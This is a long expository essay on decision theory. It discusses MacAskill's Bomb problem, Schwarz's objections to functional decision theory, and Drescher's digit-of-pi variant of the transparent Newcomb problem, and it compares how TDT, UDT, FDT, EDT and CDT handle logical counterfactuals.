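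The horror of the example may also distort people's judgment. One commenter on MacAskill's essay imagined a button that pays $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the presser to death. The commenter thought most people would not press it, although no predictor is involved and the odds are extremely favorable. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left is then the better policy if Omega errs less than once in eleven forecasts. At an error rate of 1%, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $99. The unlucky agent who pays $1,000 when it could have paid $100 still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but far fewer people would call that choice mad.

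### Schwarz's objections

A similar dispute had begun before Bomb. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published objections that grew out of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In his example, an agent faces ruin unless it pays a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the agent knows that nothing like this will happen to it again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

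Yudkowsky and Soares had openly accepted this kind of consequence. In their blackmail problem, disclosure would cost the agent $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000 to stay silent. The blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusers therefore lose $900 on average, while payers always receive the threat and lose $1,000. The FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, knowing that the blackmailer made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. Bomb has the same structure, with a worse penalty and a far more accurate predictor.

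Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts, but he disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents already facing blackmail, those who follow CDT lose less. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats, but that depends on their surroundings, and someone could set out to punish them. He would prefer to judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, however the agent got into them. Taking Right wins in Bomb by that test, though it loses by Demski's test. He also points out that a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse blackmail because it would rather suffer than submit. This works well for blackmail, but in Bomb the agent would have to prefer burning to death over paying $100, and hardly anyone would want that preference.

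Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, concerns how much an agent following FDT must imagine changing. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT. One reader objected that if each father certainly decided as his son does, the story would need an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz replied that he had meant a likely connection, not a certain one. The case is awkward for FDT, but it mostly doesn't affect the argument for Left, because Omega's forecast is about this agent, not everyone who follows FDT.

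Schwarz's technical objection is that FDT requires impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical claim, so if the function returns "Right", supposing that it returns "Left" implies both that the bomb is there and that it isn't. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes Left, which is an ordinary possibility. Demski's answer to MacAskill also applies here. The case for Left needs no impossible suppositions, because comparing policies by their prior odds is enough. The objection therefore weakens FDT's derivation of Left but not UDT's.

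*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends FDT in a philosophy journal with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT, including one in which the best act is dominated according to CDT. The rivals' failures elsewhere give some reason to tolerate FDT's strange verdict in Bomb, but a reader who finds Left absurd can take those failures as evidence that all three theories are wrong.

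### How the bomb got there

MacAskill states how often Omega errs but not how. Let s be the chance of finding a bomb for an agent that would take Left beside it, and t the chance for an agent that would take Right. Being willing to take Left is the better policy when

s × V < t × $100.

If a life is valued at $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if a bomb is more than 100,000 times as likely for an agent that would take Right as for one that would take Left. That ratio depends on the source of the predictor's error. CDT and EDT take Right in every row below because the agent can see the bomb.

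| Source of the error | s | t | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip after a correct simulation | 10⁻²⁴ | almost 1 | Left |
| The simulation saw an empty Left | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ | Right |
| The simulation was of a different sort of agent | equal to t | equal to s | Right |

In the first row, the simulated agent saw a bomb and took Left, but a fault in the machinery put a real bomb in Left anyway. The advance calculation describes this situation, and the numbers are the same if a random fault occurs inside the simulation instead. An agent committed to Left can infer from the bomb that something went wrong this time, but FDT and UDT still give weight to all the cases in which nothing goes wrong.

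The second row comes from a commenter on MacAskill's essay who asked what the simulated agent sees. If Omega showed it an empty box, it took Left, as anyone would. The prediction then doesn't depend on what the agent does when it sees a bomb. Being willing to pay $100 in that situation therefore doesn't make a bomb more likely, and all four theories recommend Right.

Suppose Omega always leaves a truthful note and forecasts what the agent will do after reading it. An agent that does the opposite of whatever the note predicts would make every forecast wrong, as the contrarian does in the visible-box problem. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* worked out that an Omega with the stated error rate could therefore almost never leave truthful notes. In the commenter's model, if any note that appears is very likely to be true, the best policy is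 to take Left when there is no note and Right after reading that Omega forecast Right. On that reading, MacAskill attributed to FDT a verdict it does not give.

In the third row, Omega's model leaves out whatever leads this agent to take Left, so the agent's policy cannot prevent the bomb from being placed. This requires the model to fail for agents of this kind in general, so one corrupted simulation is not enough.

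A false note changes the verdicts only if the agent cannot see into Left. Suppose the boxes are closed, and Omega falsely writes "I forecast Right" to one in a million of the agents it expects to take Left. For an agent that does take Left, the chance of a bomb given that note is about 10⁻¹⁸. FDT and UDT take Left, and now EDT does too, because taking Left would be strong evidence that the note is false. Under CDT, the choice depends on what the agent expects to do. An agent that expects to take Left disbelieves the note and takes Left, while one that expects to take Right believes the note and pays to take Right.

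Omega may also be less accurate than advertised. Suppose that before looking, an agent committed to Left thought there was a one in a billion chance that Omega was a fraud who plants a bomb for everybody. Once it sees the bomb, it should be almost certain that Omega is a fraud, because a genuine error was a million billion times less likely. But UDT still uses the odds from before the agent looked. At those odds, the risk of fraud adds one cent to the average cost of taking Left, while taking Right costs $100, so UDT takes Left even though the agent is nearly sure that a fraud planted the bomb. UDT takes Right only if the initial chance of fraud was above one in 100,000. Hardly anyone could be sure enough of a predictor's record to put the chance of fraud below that, so an ordinary person who followed UDT would take Right and pay the $100.

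## A predictor that mixes its forecast with a digit of pi

In the ordinary visible-box problem, an agent that would take both boxes finds the million only if Omega predicts wrongly. Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, described a variant in which such an agent sometimes finds the million even though Omega's forecast is never wrong. He had raised it with Yudkowsky as a possible flaw in TDT, and Yudkowsky suggested posting it online.

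Omega uses two modules to decide whether to put the million in the large box. Module D simulates the agent and returns "true" if the agent would one-box on seeing the million. Module E computes one digit of pi and returns "true" if that digit is zero. Omega picks the digit's position at random from positions too distant for the agent to calculate, and tells the agent the position. The agent has no reason to favor any of the ten digits, so it gives zero a probability of 0.1. Omega puts the million in the box if exactly one of the modules returns "true".

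| On seeing a full box, the agent would | Digit is not zero (0.9) | Digit is zero (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | full | empty |
| take both | empty | full |

The agent sees the million and badly wants the digit to be zero. Wei Dai, who analyzed the problem in the comments, valued a zero at $1 billion. This sum only measures how much the agent cares, and nobody pays it. Another commenter imagined a green light that flashes when module E returns "true", and an agent that badly wants to see it flash.

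Drescher added the condition "on seeing the million" in an edit. The condition is necessary because, if D forecast the agent's actual choice instead, Omega could not follow the rule with a contrarian when the digit was not zero, or with a conformist when the digit was zero.

Drescher thinks the agent clearly should take one box, because it has no choice about the digits of pi. TDT, as Yudkowsky had explained it to him, recommends taking both.

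### How TDT comes to choose a digit of pi

When a TDT agent imagines a different output for its decision computation, it also varies every computation that depends on that one. Omega's simulator may run different code from the agent, so without this rule an imagined change in the agent's output might not change the forecast, and TDT would then have no reason to one-box. Yudkowsky concedes in his online outline of the theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, that he has not fully worked out how to represent computations that depend on one another.

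Drescher asked Yudkowsky what "depends on" means here. Yudkowsky answered that another computation depends on the agent's if, given what the agent already knows, supposing a particular output for the agent's computation allows new conclusions about the other's output. In the best-behaved cases, each possible output of the agent's computation implies one exact output for the other.

Module D passes this test, as it should. But so does module E once the agent has seen the million:

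1. The box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. Suppose the agent's computation returns "one box". Then D is true, so E is false and the digit is not zero.
3. Suppose it returns "both". Then D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero.

Each supposed decision implies an exact output for E, so E counts even among the best-behaved cases. TDT therefore treats the digit as varying with the decision. One-boxing appears to yield $1,000,000 and a nonzero digit. Taking both boxes appears to yield $1,001,000 and a zero, which the agent values at $1 billion, so the agent takes both.

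The same mistake is easy to see with a stairway lamp that has one switch at the bottom of the stairs and one at the top, and is lit when exactly one of them is up. A person at the bottom who sees the lamp lit and the bottom switch down can infer that the top switch is up. Flipping the bottom switch would turn off the lamp without moving the top switch. Yudkowsky's test finds facts that the agent could infer from its decision, and TDT then treats them as determined by the decision. In Drescher's problem, the digit corresponds to the top switch and the contents of the box to the lamp.

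TDT usually leaves the $1,000 because the other box would otherwise have been empty. The test also removes this reason. The supposed change in D brings a supposed change in E, and the two cancel, so the box stays full whichever output the agent imagines. By this calculation, TDT would take both boxes for the extra $1,000 even if the agent did not care about the digit. Drescher gives the agent a strong preference about the digit, which makes the error more obvious because the agent now acts in order to make a digit of pi zero.

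One commenter thought the difficulty was only verbal, and saw nothing wrong with saying, in Yudkowsky's sense, that the acidity of water "depends on" a litmus test because the test allows us to infer it. Drescher replied that the word has consequences in TDT, because the procedure alters whatever meets its test for dependence. Another commenter suggested that the agent's choice might influence which digit Omega uses, so the agent would be selecting a digit rather than changing one. But any sufficiently distant position in pi serves Omega's purpose, whatever the agent decides. Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and proposed repairs that treat what the agent learned from the box differently from what it could prove.

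### EDT and CDT also take both boxes

EDT recommends the same act without testing for dependence. It compares what the agent should expect from each act, given that the box is full. If the agent takes both boxes, D was false, so the digit must be zero. If the agent takes one, the digit is not zero. The values are again $1,001,001,000 for taking both and $1,000,000 for taking one.

With a perfect Omega and no hidden bit, EDT gave no recommendation at a full box, because taking both boxes there had probability zero. The digit removes this problem because an agent that gives probability q to one-boxing at a full box has a (1 − q) × 0.1 chance of finding the million and taking both, even though Omega forecasts perfectly.

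This agreement with EDT is awkward because Yudkowsky designed TDT partly to avoid EDT's mistakes. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he mainly criticizes EDT for its advice in the smoking lesion problem, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking does no harm. EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. In Drescher's problem, TDT treats the digit of pi much as EDT treats the gene.

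An agent following CDT also takes both boxes, but only for the $1,000. CDT holds the digit and the contents of the box fixed, so the agent's hope for a zero makes no difference to the choice. If there were a fee for taking the second box, this agent would pay at most $1,000, while agents following EDT or the original TDT would pay just over $1 billion.

### Wei Dai's program

Dai replied to Drescher by writing the problem as a short computer program and asking what UDT would do in it. His first statement of UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent as a program with source code S that receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. Here the relevant input is the position of the digit, written i, and what the agent sees in the large box. The output is 1 for one-boxing and 0 for taking both. In words, the program runs as follows:

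1. Set E to 1 if the i-th digit of pi is zero, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set D to Omega's forecast of what S returns when its input is i and a full box.
3. Check whether exactly one of D and E is 1.
4. If so, the box is full. Run S on i and a full box, and call its output C.
5. In that case, the payout is $1,001,000 − C × $1,000 + E × $1,000,000,000.
6. If not, the box is empty. Run S on i and an empty box, and call its output C.
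7. In that case, the payout is $1,000 − C × $1,000 + E × $1,000,000,000.

UDT looks for the version of S with the highest average payout. Here that means comparing the four policies.

| Policy | If the digit is zero (0.1) | If the digit is not zero (0.9) | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | $1,000,001,000 (empty box) | $1,000,000 (full box) | $100,900,100 |
| Always one box | $1,000,000,000 (empty box) | $1,000,000 (full box) | $100,900,000 |
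| Always both | $1,001,001,000 (full box) | $1,000 (empty box) | $100,101,000 |
| Contrarian | $1,001,001,000 (full box) | $0 (empty box) | $100,100,100 |

The conformist does best, so UDT one-boxes at a full box. Taking the thousand from beside an empty box is again undisputed, so the policies to compare are one-boxing at a full box, which averages $100,900,100, and two-boxing there, which averages $100,101,000. The digit is zero one time in ten under either policy, so the billion adds $100,000,000 to both averages and cancels. It would also cancel if a zero were worth a trillion dollars. The $799,100 difference comes entirely from the boxes.

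A UDT agent makes this calculation even after seeing the million. Because it never adds "exactly one of D and E is true" to its premises, supposing that it makes a particular decision implies nothing about the digit.

Before looking, an EDT agent would agree with UDT's figures and would pay up to $799,100 to bind itself to one-boxing.

An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,000,000 more than the conformist if the digit is zero, and $999,000 less otherwise. UDT therefore recommends one-boxing at a full box as long as the probability of a zero is below 999/1,999, or about 0.4998. An agent that knew the digit before choosing might calculate differently.

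Drescher agreed with Dai's answer but doubted that Dai's program justified it. Dai uses the same code, S, for the agent that chooses and the agent that Omega examines. Drescher wrote a second program in which Omega examines a separate piece of code, S1, that happens to return the same outputs as S. Changing S then doesn't affect the forecast, so the best S takes both boxes whenever the large one is full. If S1 one-boxes, this gains $900 on average, since the large box is full nine times in ten. The two programs give the same result for whatever S actually returns and differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else, which is what a decision theory is supposed to work out. Drescher worried that Dai had assumed the answer when he chose how to write the problem down.

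Dai replied that S is a fixed piece of code, not a variable. A UDT agent considers every program that might describe its world and checks which of them run S on the inputs it is now receiving, including Omega's honest account of the rules. Another commenter said that Drescher's second program describes an Omega that examines somebody else. Neither reply answers Drescher's question of when two physically different computations should count as the same one. The question also arises for FDT, which needs a diagram showing what depends on the agent's decision function. But the doubt concerns only D, because S doesn't appear in the line that sets E in either program. Even an agent that accepted the second program would therefore take both boxes for the $1,000 and not for the digit.

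### Counting agents

Drescher also gave a check that requires no theory. Imagine many trials, each with a different chooser and a different digit, in which every chooser badly wants their digit to be zero. Suppose 1,000 of them would one-box on seeing a full box and 1,000 would take both. About 100 people in each group get a zero, so taking both doesn't make zeros more common. But the million appears for about 900 of the one-boxers and only about 100 of the two-boxers.

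The agent in this problem faces the choice only once. When a commenter asked about this, Drescher answered that the distribution of results over many similar trials is still a guide to the probabilities in a single trial.

A full box tells an agent about the digit only if the agent has some idea of its own disposition. Let q again be the agent's probability, before looking, that it will one-box at a full box. After seeing one, it should give a zero digit the probability

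(1 − q) × 0.1 / (q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.1).

| Agent's view of itself before looking | Chance of a full box | Chance of a zero, given a full box | Chance of a zero, given an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain it would one-box | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% sure it would one-box | 0.82 | about 0.012 | 0.5 |
| Evenly unsure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% sure it would take both | 0.18 | 0.5 | about 0.012 |
| Certain it would take both | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

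An agent that knows it is a one-boxer can infer from the box whether the digit is zero. One commenter reasoned that since the box was full and they were a one-boxer, the digit was not zero and they would leave with the million. An agent that sees a full box and knows it will take both learns with equal certainty that the digit is zero.

After looking, the evenly unsure agent raises its probability of being a one-boxer from 0.5 to 0.9, but its probability that the digit is zero stays at 0.1. Its disposition and the digit were unrelated before it looked, but now learning either one would reveal the other. The agent knows that once it decides, it will know whether the digit is zero, which makes it tempting to pick the decision that would bring better news.

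Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that the visible contents also reflect Omega's foresight about anything that might affect the decision, and that this information could easily be worth more than a million dollars. Suppose that in the ordinary visible-box problem, an agent resolves to one-box on seeing a full box only if it rains that afternoon. If Omega can foresee the weather and the agent keeps its resolution, a full box means that it will rain. The agent may be glad to know this, but its resolution has no effect on the weather.

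### The two-boxers who got their zero

A commenter objected that Drescher had counted the wrong people. Among two-boxers who saw the million, the share who got both the million and the zero was 100%, not 10%. The commenter's agent has already seen the million, so by taking both boxes it seems to be choosing to join that group.

Drescher answered that it isn't, provided the box would probably have been empty if the agent had been going to take both. Seeing that the box is full doesn't tell the agent what would have been in it if the agent had decided differently. He added that the same question arises in the ordinary visible-box problem, and he did not want to repeat that whole debate.

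The commenter agreed with him about the ordinary problem but thought Drescher's was different. With a perfect Omega and no digit, no two-boxer ever finds the million, so there is no group of two-boxers who find it to join. In Drescher's problem that group exists, and its members win more than anyone else.

Drescher's answer won't persuade a follower of CDT, who denies that the contents would have been different. But part of the objection fails even if the contents are held fixed. The 100 two-boxers who found the million did so because their digits were already zero, unlike those of the other 900. If the same 100 people had been one-boxers, their digits would still have been zero, and they would have learned this from an empty box. So the billion gives nobody a reason to take both boxes, and the two sides are left with their existing disagreement over the $1,000.

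### How far this Omega resembles one that is 90% accurate

An agent that doesn't care about the digit faces the same odds as with an Omega that errs one time in ten. A one-boxer finds the million with probability 0.9 and a two-boxer with probability 0.1. Without the billion, the conformist expects $900,100 and the agent that always takes both boxes expects $101,000, the same as under Drescher's original fill rule at r = 0.9.

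If a two-boxer left with $1,001,000, the forecast would seem wrong to an onlooker who didn't know about the digit. One commenter insisted that it was wrong, since Omega would not have given the million to a two-boxer. Drescher replied that the forecast was correct and that Omega had filled the box because the digit was zero, as the rule required.

The resemblance weakens if Omega reuses the same digit of pi. An ordinary 90% accurate Omega that plays many rounds with the same two-boxer will wrongly fill the box in about one round in ten. With a reused digit, the box will be full for that two-boxer in every round or in none. The apparent errors look like independent chance only if Omega picks a new position in pi each round.

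The apparent errors are also predictable in principle. Neal requires that a participant's probability of a correct prediction not depend on, among other things, knowledge of the predictor's method. An agent that knew the rule but not the digit would still put the chance that the box matched its policy at 0.9 before looking. With a fast enough computer and enough time, it could calculate the digit and change that probability to 0 or 1.

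For TDT, the source of the apparent error matters even when the agent can't calculate it. When a forecast is only probably right, Yudkowsky recommends drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, with a separate term for any physical accident that might make the prediction wrong. He calls this somewhat ad hoc. Drescher's problem requires representing mathematical and physical uncertainty together, which Yudkowsky says is beyond the scope of his essay.

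Suppose Omega drew a marble from a set of ten, one of which was black, and used "the marble is black" instead of "the digit is zero". The draw is not a computation, so Yudkowsky's test of dependence would not apply to it. A TDT agent would hold the color fixed while considering different decisions, and if it were evenly unsure of its own disposition, it would one-box, even if it wanted the marble to be black. An EDT agent would take both boxes in either version, and a UDT agent would take one. Only TDT's recommendation changes when a digit of pi replaces the marble, even though the agent knows equally little about both.

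## Learning a mathematical fact by looking in a box

The original TDT agent infers from the full box that exactly one of D (Omega's forecast) and E (the digit test) is true. It holds that fixed while it imagines each choice, and so it tries to choose a digit of pi. Yudkowsky agreed with Drescher that the agent should instead hold the digit fixed and let the contents of the box vary. Much of the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* is about what general rule would make an agent do this.

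### Mathematical facts as causes

Yudkowsky used the diagrams of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. To find out what would happen if a variable were different, one sets that variable by hand, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. An earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, so hearing the alarm is evidence of an earthquake, but setting off the alarm by hand does not cause one. Ordinary logic has no such direction, since "A or B", "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" all mean the same thing.

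Pearl's diagrams have no place for uncertainty about mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that they need one, even for people with no interest in decision theory. Suppose an engineer inspects every part of two calculators, sets both to multiply the same two large numbers, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. The engineer knows all the physical facts that determine the two displays but hasn't worked out the product. In Pearl's system, once someone knows all the common causes of two events, learning about one should reveal nothing more about the other. Yet the engineer could learn what the display on Venus shows from a report of the one on Mars. Yudkowsky concluded that the diagram needs a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each calculator.

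The node is also useful when calculators make mistakes. Suppose a sum is equally likely to be 17 or 18, and each of three calculators independently shows the wrong one 10% of the time. If two show 17 and one shows 18, the answer is 17 with probability 90%. The natural model treats the true answer as a cause and the displays as its unreliable effects. Yudkowsky thought it might be more principled to be uncertain instead about which mathematical fact each calculator is responding to, since a faulty calculator may be computing something else.

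One commenter proposed avoiding mathematical nodes. The engineer could treat every product as known and the inputs as unknown. A display of 56,088 on Mars would then be evidence that someone had typed 123 × 456 into both machines. This makes the common cause an ordinary physical one, but the engineer has to pretend not to know what the calculators are multiplying.

The calculator example supports drawing one node for the agent's decision, with arrows to the agent's act and to Omega's forecast, but it gives no reason to connect that decision to a digit of pi. Before the agent looks in the box, learning the decision would reveal nothing about the digit, and learning the digit would reveal nothing about the decision.

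### Two graphs for the digit problem

Yudkowsky saw two ways to keep the digit fixed. One is to draw a graph of mathematics in which arrows show which facts make other facts true. The agent's decision has an arrow to D. D and E each have an arrow to the compound fact "exactly one of D and E is true", which has an arrow to the box. If the agent imagines a different decision, D, the compound fact and the box all change, but E does not, because no arrow leads to it.

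The other way is to treat mathematical facts learned by reasoning differently from those learned by looking. The agent inferred that exactly one of D and E is true from a box that it believes Omega filled by that rule, without proving it. So the agent models the box as a physical effect of both D and E and does not add this fact to its mathematical premises. Changing the decision again changes D and the box, but not E.

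| | What an imagined change of decision alters | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original TDT | D and E | the compound fact and the box |
| Graph of mathematical facts | D, the compound fact and the box | E |
| Box as a common effect | D and the box | E |

The two repairs give the same result here, but the graph of mathematical facts needs an order of dependence throughout mathematics, while the common-effect graph only requires the agent to keep track of how it learned something. Yudkowsky preferred the common-effect graph.

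Yudkowsky did think mathematicians have some sense of what depends on what. Before anyone knew whether the Taniyama conjecture was true, they accepted that it implied Fermat's Last Theorem. They would not have treated this the same way as "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", which is equally valid because a contradiction implies everything. This shows that some implications are more informative than others, but not which fact depends on which. Yudkowsky conceded that this was not settled in Drescher's problem either. The values of D, E and the compound fact are equally fixed, and changing any of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

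Commenters also objected that if anything follows from a false mathematical claim, the graph gives no useful answer. Schwarz later raised the same difficulty for FDT. They added that many mathematical facts imply each other, so the arrows would run in circles, and that any interesting theory contains infinitely many facts. Drescher doubted that counterfactuals about mathematics in general make sense. He added that anyone who could evaluate them could ask whether one-boxing would lead to a million, without needing the rest of TDT. Dai said that UDT took roughly this approach, and he still did not see what the additional parts of TDT were for.

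### A boundary around a finished computation

Yudkowsky then turned the common-effect graph into a more general rule. When a computation of the agent's decision finishes and affects something physical, the agent should draw a causal boundary around the result and treat everything the result influences as an ordinary physical effect downstream of it. In Drescher's problem, the output of Omega's simulator becomes a physical event in Omega's machinery, which combines it with the digit test and fills the box or leaves it empty. When the agent imagines a different decision, it recalculates the simulator's output and the contents of the box, but does not reason back from the box to the digit.

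The idea behind the rule is that an agent controls something only if its connection to the agent's decision does not come from somebody having already computed that decision. Without this restriction, Omega could connect a decision to anything. For example, Omega could check the weather, predict the agent's choice, and truthfully report that exactly one of "it is raining" and "the agent will one-box" is true. The original TDT agent would then believe that it could stop the rain by one-boxing.

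Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked ad hoc, but it also solved a problem he had not had in mind. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. In that problem, Omega truthfully tells an agent playing this game that the agent will make the same choice as Agent X, which is a sheet of paper with "Defect" written on it.

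Under the original test of dependence, if the agent cooperates, then Agent X cooperates too, so TDT recommends cooperating even though Agent X is a sheet of paper. The boundary rule prevents this if Omega found the match by simulating the agent and comparing the result with the paper. A different decision would have changed the result of the comparison but not the word on the paper, so the agent should defect and take its $1,000.

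The agent should instead cooperate if it examines its own code and Agent X's code and proves that they return the same output without learning which output. Nobody has yet computed the decision, so there is no boundary, and Agent X's choice varies with the agent's own.

Some commenters thought the agent should cooperate in the original case as well. They argued that Omega's statement leaves only two possibilities, and mutual cooperation is the better one, whatever the reason for the match. Another commenter replied that Omega could also say that the agent's answer will match a digit of pi, and this would not let the agent choose the digit. The reply is convincing if the agent knows that Agent X is a sheet reading "Defect". An agent that would cooperate on hearing the statement gains nothing, because Omega could not truthfully make the statement to it, and it would still be playing against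 the same sheet.

An agent has a better reason to cooperate if it does not know what Agent X is. Suppose Omega announces a match whenever the announcement would be true and otherwise stays silent, and the agent defects if it hears nothing. Compared with always defecting, a policy of cooperating when Omega announces a match gains $999,000 if Agent X is a copy of the agent, makes no difference if it is a sheet reading "Defect", and loses $1,000 if it is a sheet reading "Cooperate". The policy is therefore better as long as a copy is more than 1/999 as likely as a sheet reading "Cooperate".

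### Reading a theorem off a machine

Drescher doubted that anyone could separate reasoning from observation. Suppose he gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover, and it reports that the conjecture is true. He learns this by looking at a machine, but the machine derived it mathematically. If a TDT agent may not use such results when it works out what depends on what, he expected it to make even worse mistakes. But if it may use them, Omega can present the contents of the box in the same form. Omega simulates the universe from its physical laws and starting conditions, establishes that this program leads to a million dollars in the box, and tells the agent. The agent then knows without looking that the box is full, because this is a theorem about a program. Drescher added that one could regard the universe as a computer running its own program, in which case every observation is a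 piece of mathematics.

This is a strong objection to any rule that depends on whether knowledge came from reasoning or from the senses. It is weaker against the boundary rule, which depends on whether anyone computed the agent's decision in producing that knowledge. Omega cannot simulate the universe up to the moment the box is full without also simulating its own forecast. The boundary therefore belongs around that forecast, whether the agent sees the money or hears a theorem about it. A theorem prover's report on an unrelated conjecture involves no such forecast, so the agent can use it freely.

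The second version of Agent X relies on the possibility of proving something about a decision without computing it, and this is also its weak point. If Omega could prove that exactly one of D and E is true without working out either, the rule would draw no boundary and the agent would again try to choose the digit. Nobody in the discussion explained how to tell whether a proof about a decision counts as having computed it.

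Drescher also suspected that the definitions were circular, because TDT uses its test of dependence to decide where the arrows go and so can't use the arrows to define dependence. Yudkowsky answered that mathematical uncertainty forms a network in which inferences run in both directions, and physical uncertainty forms a one-way graph built on top of it. An imagined decision spreads through the mathematical network and then only downward through the physical graph. Anything the agent learned from a physical effect of its decision has to stay in the physical graph. Yudkowsky hoped, but could not show, that this restriction was a special case of something more elegant.

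### How much the agent may learn from what it sees

A commenter suggested a shorter fix: the agent should use only proofs, not observations, to work out what depends on its decision, and then apply CDT to the resulting graph. Another commenter replied with a game in which an agent that learns nothing from its observation would do badly.

The agent picks a number C, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A hidden computation returns a number E, also 0, 1 or 2, and Omega makes a perfect forecast, D, of the agent's pick. A display shows the remainder when E − D is divided by 3. The agent wins $1, $10 or $100 if the remainder when E + C is divided by 3 is 0, 1 or 2 respectively. An agent that ignores the display wins $37 on average. If the display shows 0, E equals the forecast. An agent about to pick 0 can then infer that E is 0, which makes 2 the better pick, and an agent about to pick 2 can infer that E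 is 2, which makes 0 better. Only an agent about to pick 1 already has the best pick. An agent always wins $100 if it picks one more than the number displayed, or 0 if the display shows 2.

To win, the agent has to learn about E from the display without supposing that a different pick would change E. The boundary rule allows this. (The game has a gap like the one in the natural fill rule. If an agent would pick 0, 2 and 1 on seeing 0, 1 and 2, Omega has no truthful display to show it unless E is 0.)

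Learning from the observation can also lead the repaired theory astray in Drescher's problem. On a natural reading of Yudkowsky's rule, the agent first uses the full box to revise its probability that the digit is zero, and then holds that probability fixed while it compares decisions. Call the revised probability z, and assume that the agent would take the $1,000 from beside an empty box. The two decisions are then worth

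one-boxing: (1 − z) × $1,000,000 + z × $1,000

taking both: z × $1,001,000 + (1 − z) × $1,000.

As in UDT's calculation, the value of a zero cancels, and one-boxing is better if z is below about 0.4998. An agent that was 50% sure it would take both boxes has z = 0.1 and one-boxes. But an agent that was 90% sure has z = 0.5, so it takes both, as it expected. It reasons that the digit may well be zero, in which case one-boxing would have meant an empty box. Under this rule, the agent no longer tries to choose the digit, but its decision depends on what it expected itself to do. UDT avoids this problem because it compares policies using the original probability of 0.1.

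### Which computations count as the same

Yudkowsky assumes an arrow from the agent's decision to Omega's forecast in both of his graphs. Drescher's objection to Dai's program is about this arrow. In Dai's program, P, Omega examines the agent's own code, S. In Drescher's alternative, P1, Omega examines separate code that one-boxes, and in a companion program, P2, it examines separate code that takes both boxes. The table gives the average payouts, leaving out the billion and assuming that S takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty.

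| What S does on seeing a full box | P | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,100 | $900,100 | $100,900 |
| Both | $101,000 | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Whatever S in fact does, P gives the same payout as whichever of P1 and P2 matches the facts. But only P favors one-boxing.

One commenter regarded the program as part of the problem. On this view, two programs that give different payouts for some possible S describe different problems, and whoever posed the problem should say which one they meant. Drescher replied that the physical story was already complete and that Dai had underspecified the solution, not the problem.

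Drescher's reply is strong because two machines can compute the same thing, under a suitable translation, even if they differ in hardware, method, and how they label their inputs and outputs. He thought the programmer was similarly free to choose what to treat as an input. Dai made the sight of the full box an input to S, so S can't use it as a premise when comparing outputs. If a programmer instead wrote the full box into the program as a background fact, the program would recommend taking both boxes.

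### Later attempts

FDT inherited the problem because it too relies on logical counterfactuals, claims about what would be true if some mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that FDT would ideally use an operation that takes any mathematical statement, true or false, and returns a description of the world in which that statement holds. Nobody knows how to define this operation, so they give the agent a ready-made graph. They call finding such graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework is adequate for it.

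Yudkowsky and Soares also considered asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, which is mathematically possible. But Omega forecasts the function that the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine Omega treating that function as if it behaved like the other one, which again supposes something impossible. They were somewhat reassured that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular forecast would differ, and that people seem to do this fairly well.

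FDT handles the digit of pi correctly if its graph already reflects the right answer to Drescher's question, which the theory does not supply. In such a graph, the agent's output on seeing a full box has an arrow to the forecast, the forecast and the digit each have an arrow to the box, and no arrow connects the output to the digit. FDT then makes the same comparison as UDT and one-boxes. But an agent that drew its graph by applying Yudkowsky's original test after looking in the box would add an arrow from its output to the digit, and FDT would then recommend taking both boxes.

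MacDermott and colleagues make it easier to see which part of FDT does the work. Their mechanised causal graphs give each ordinary variable a second node for the mechanism that determines it. For the agent's act, this second node is its decision rule. Decision theories then differ in which node they vary, whether they vary it by conditioning or by setting it, and whether they also condition on what the agent has seen. Adding the digit to their graph for visible boxes, as a second cause of the box's contents, gives these results:

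| Theory | What it varies | Conditions on the full box? | Does the digit vary too? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | the act | yes | yes | both |
| CDT | the act | yes | no | both |
| Updateless EDT | the decision rule | no | no | one box |
| Updateless CDT | the decision rule | no | no | one box |
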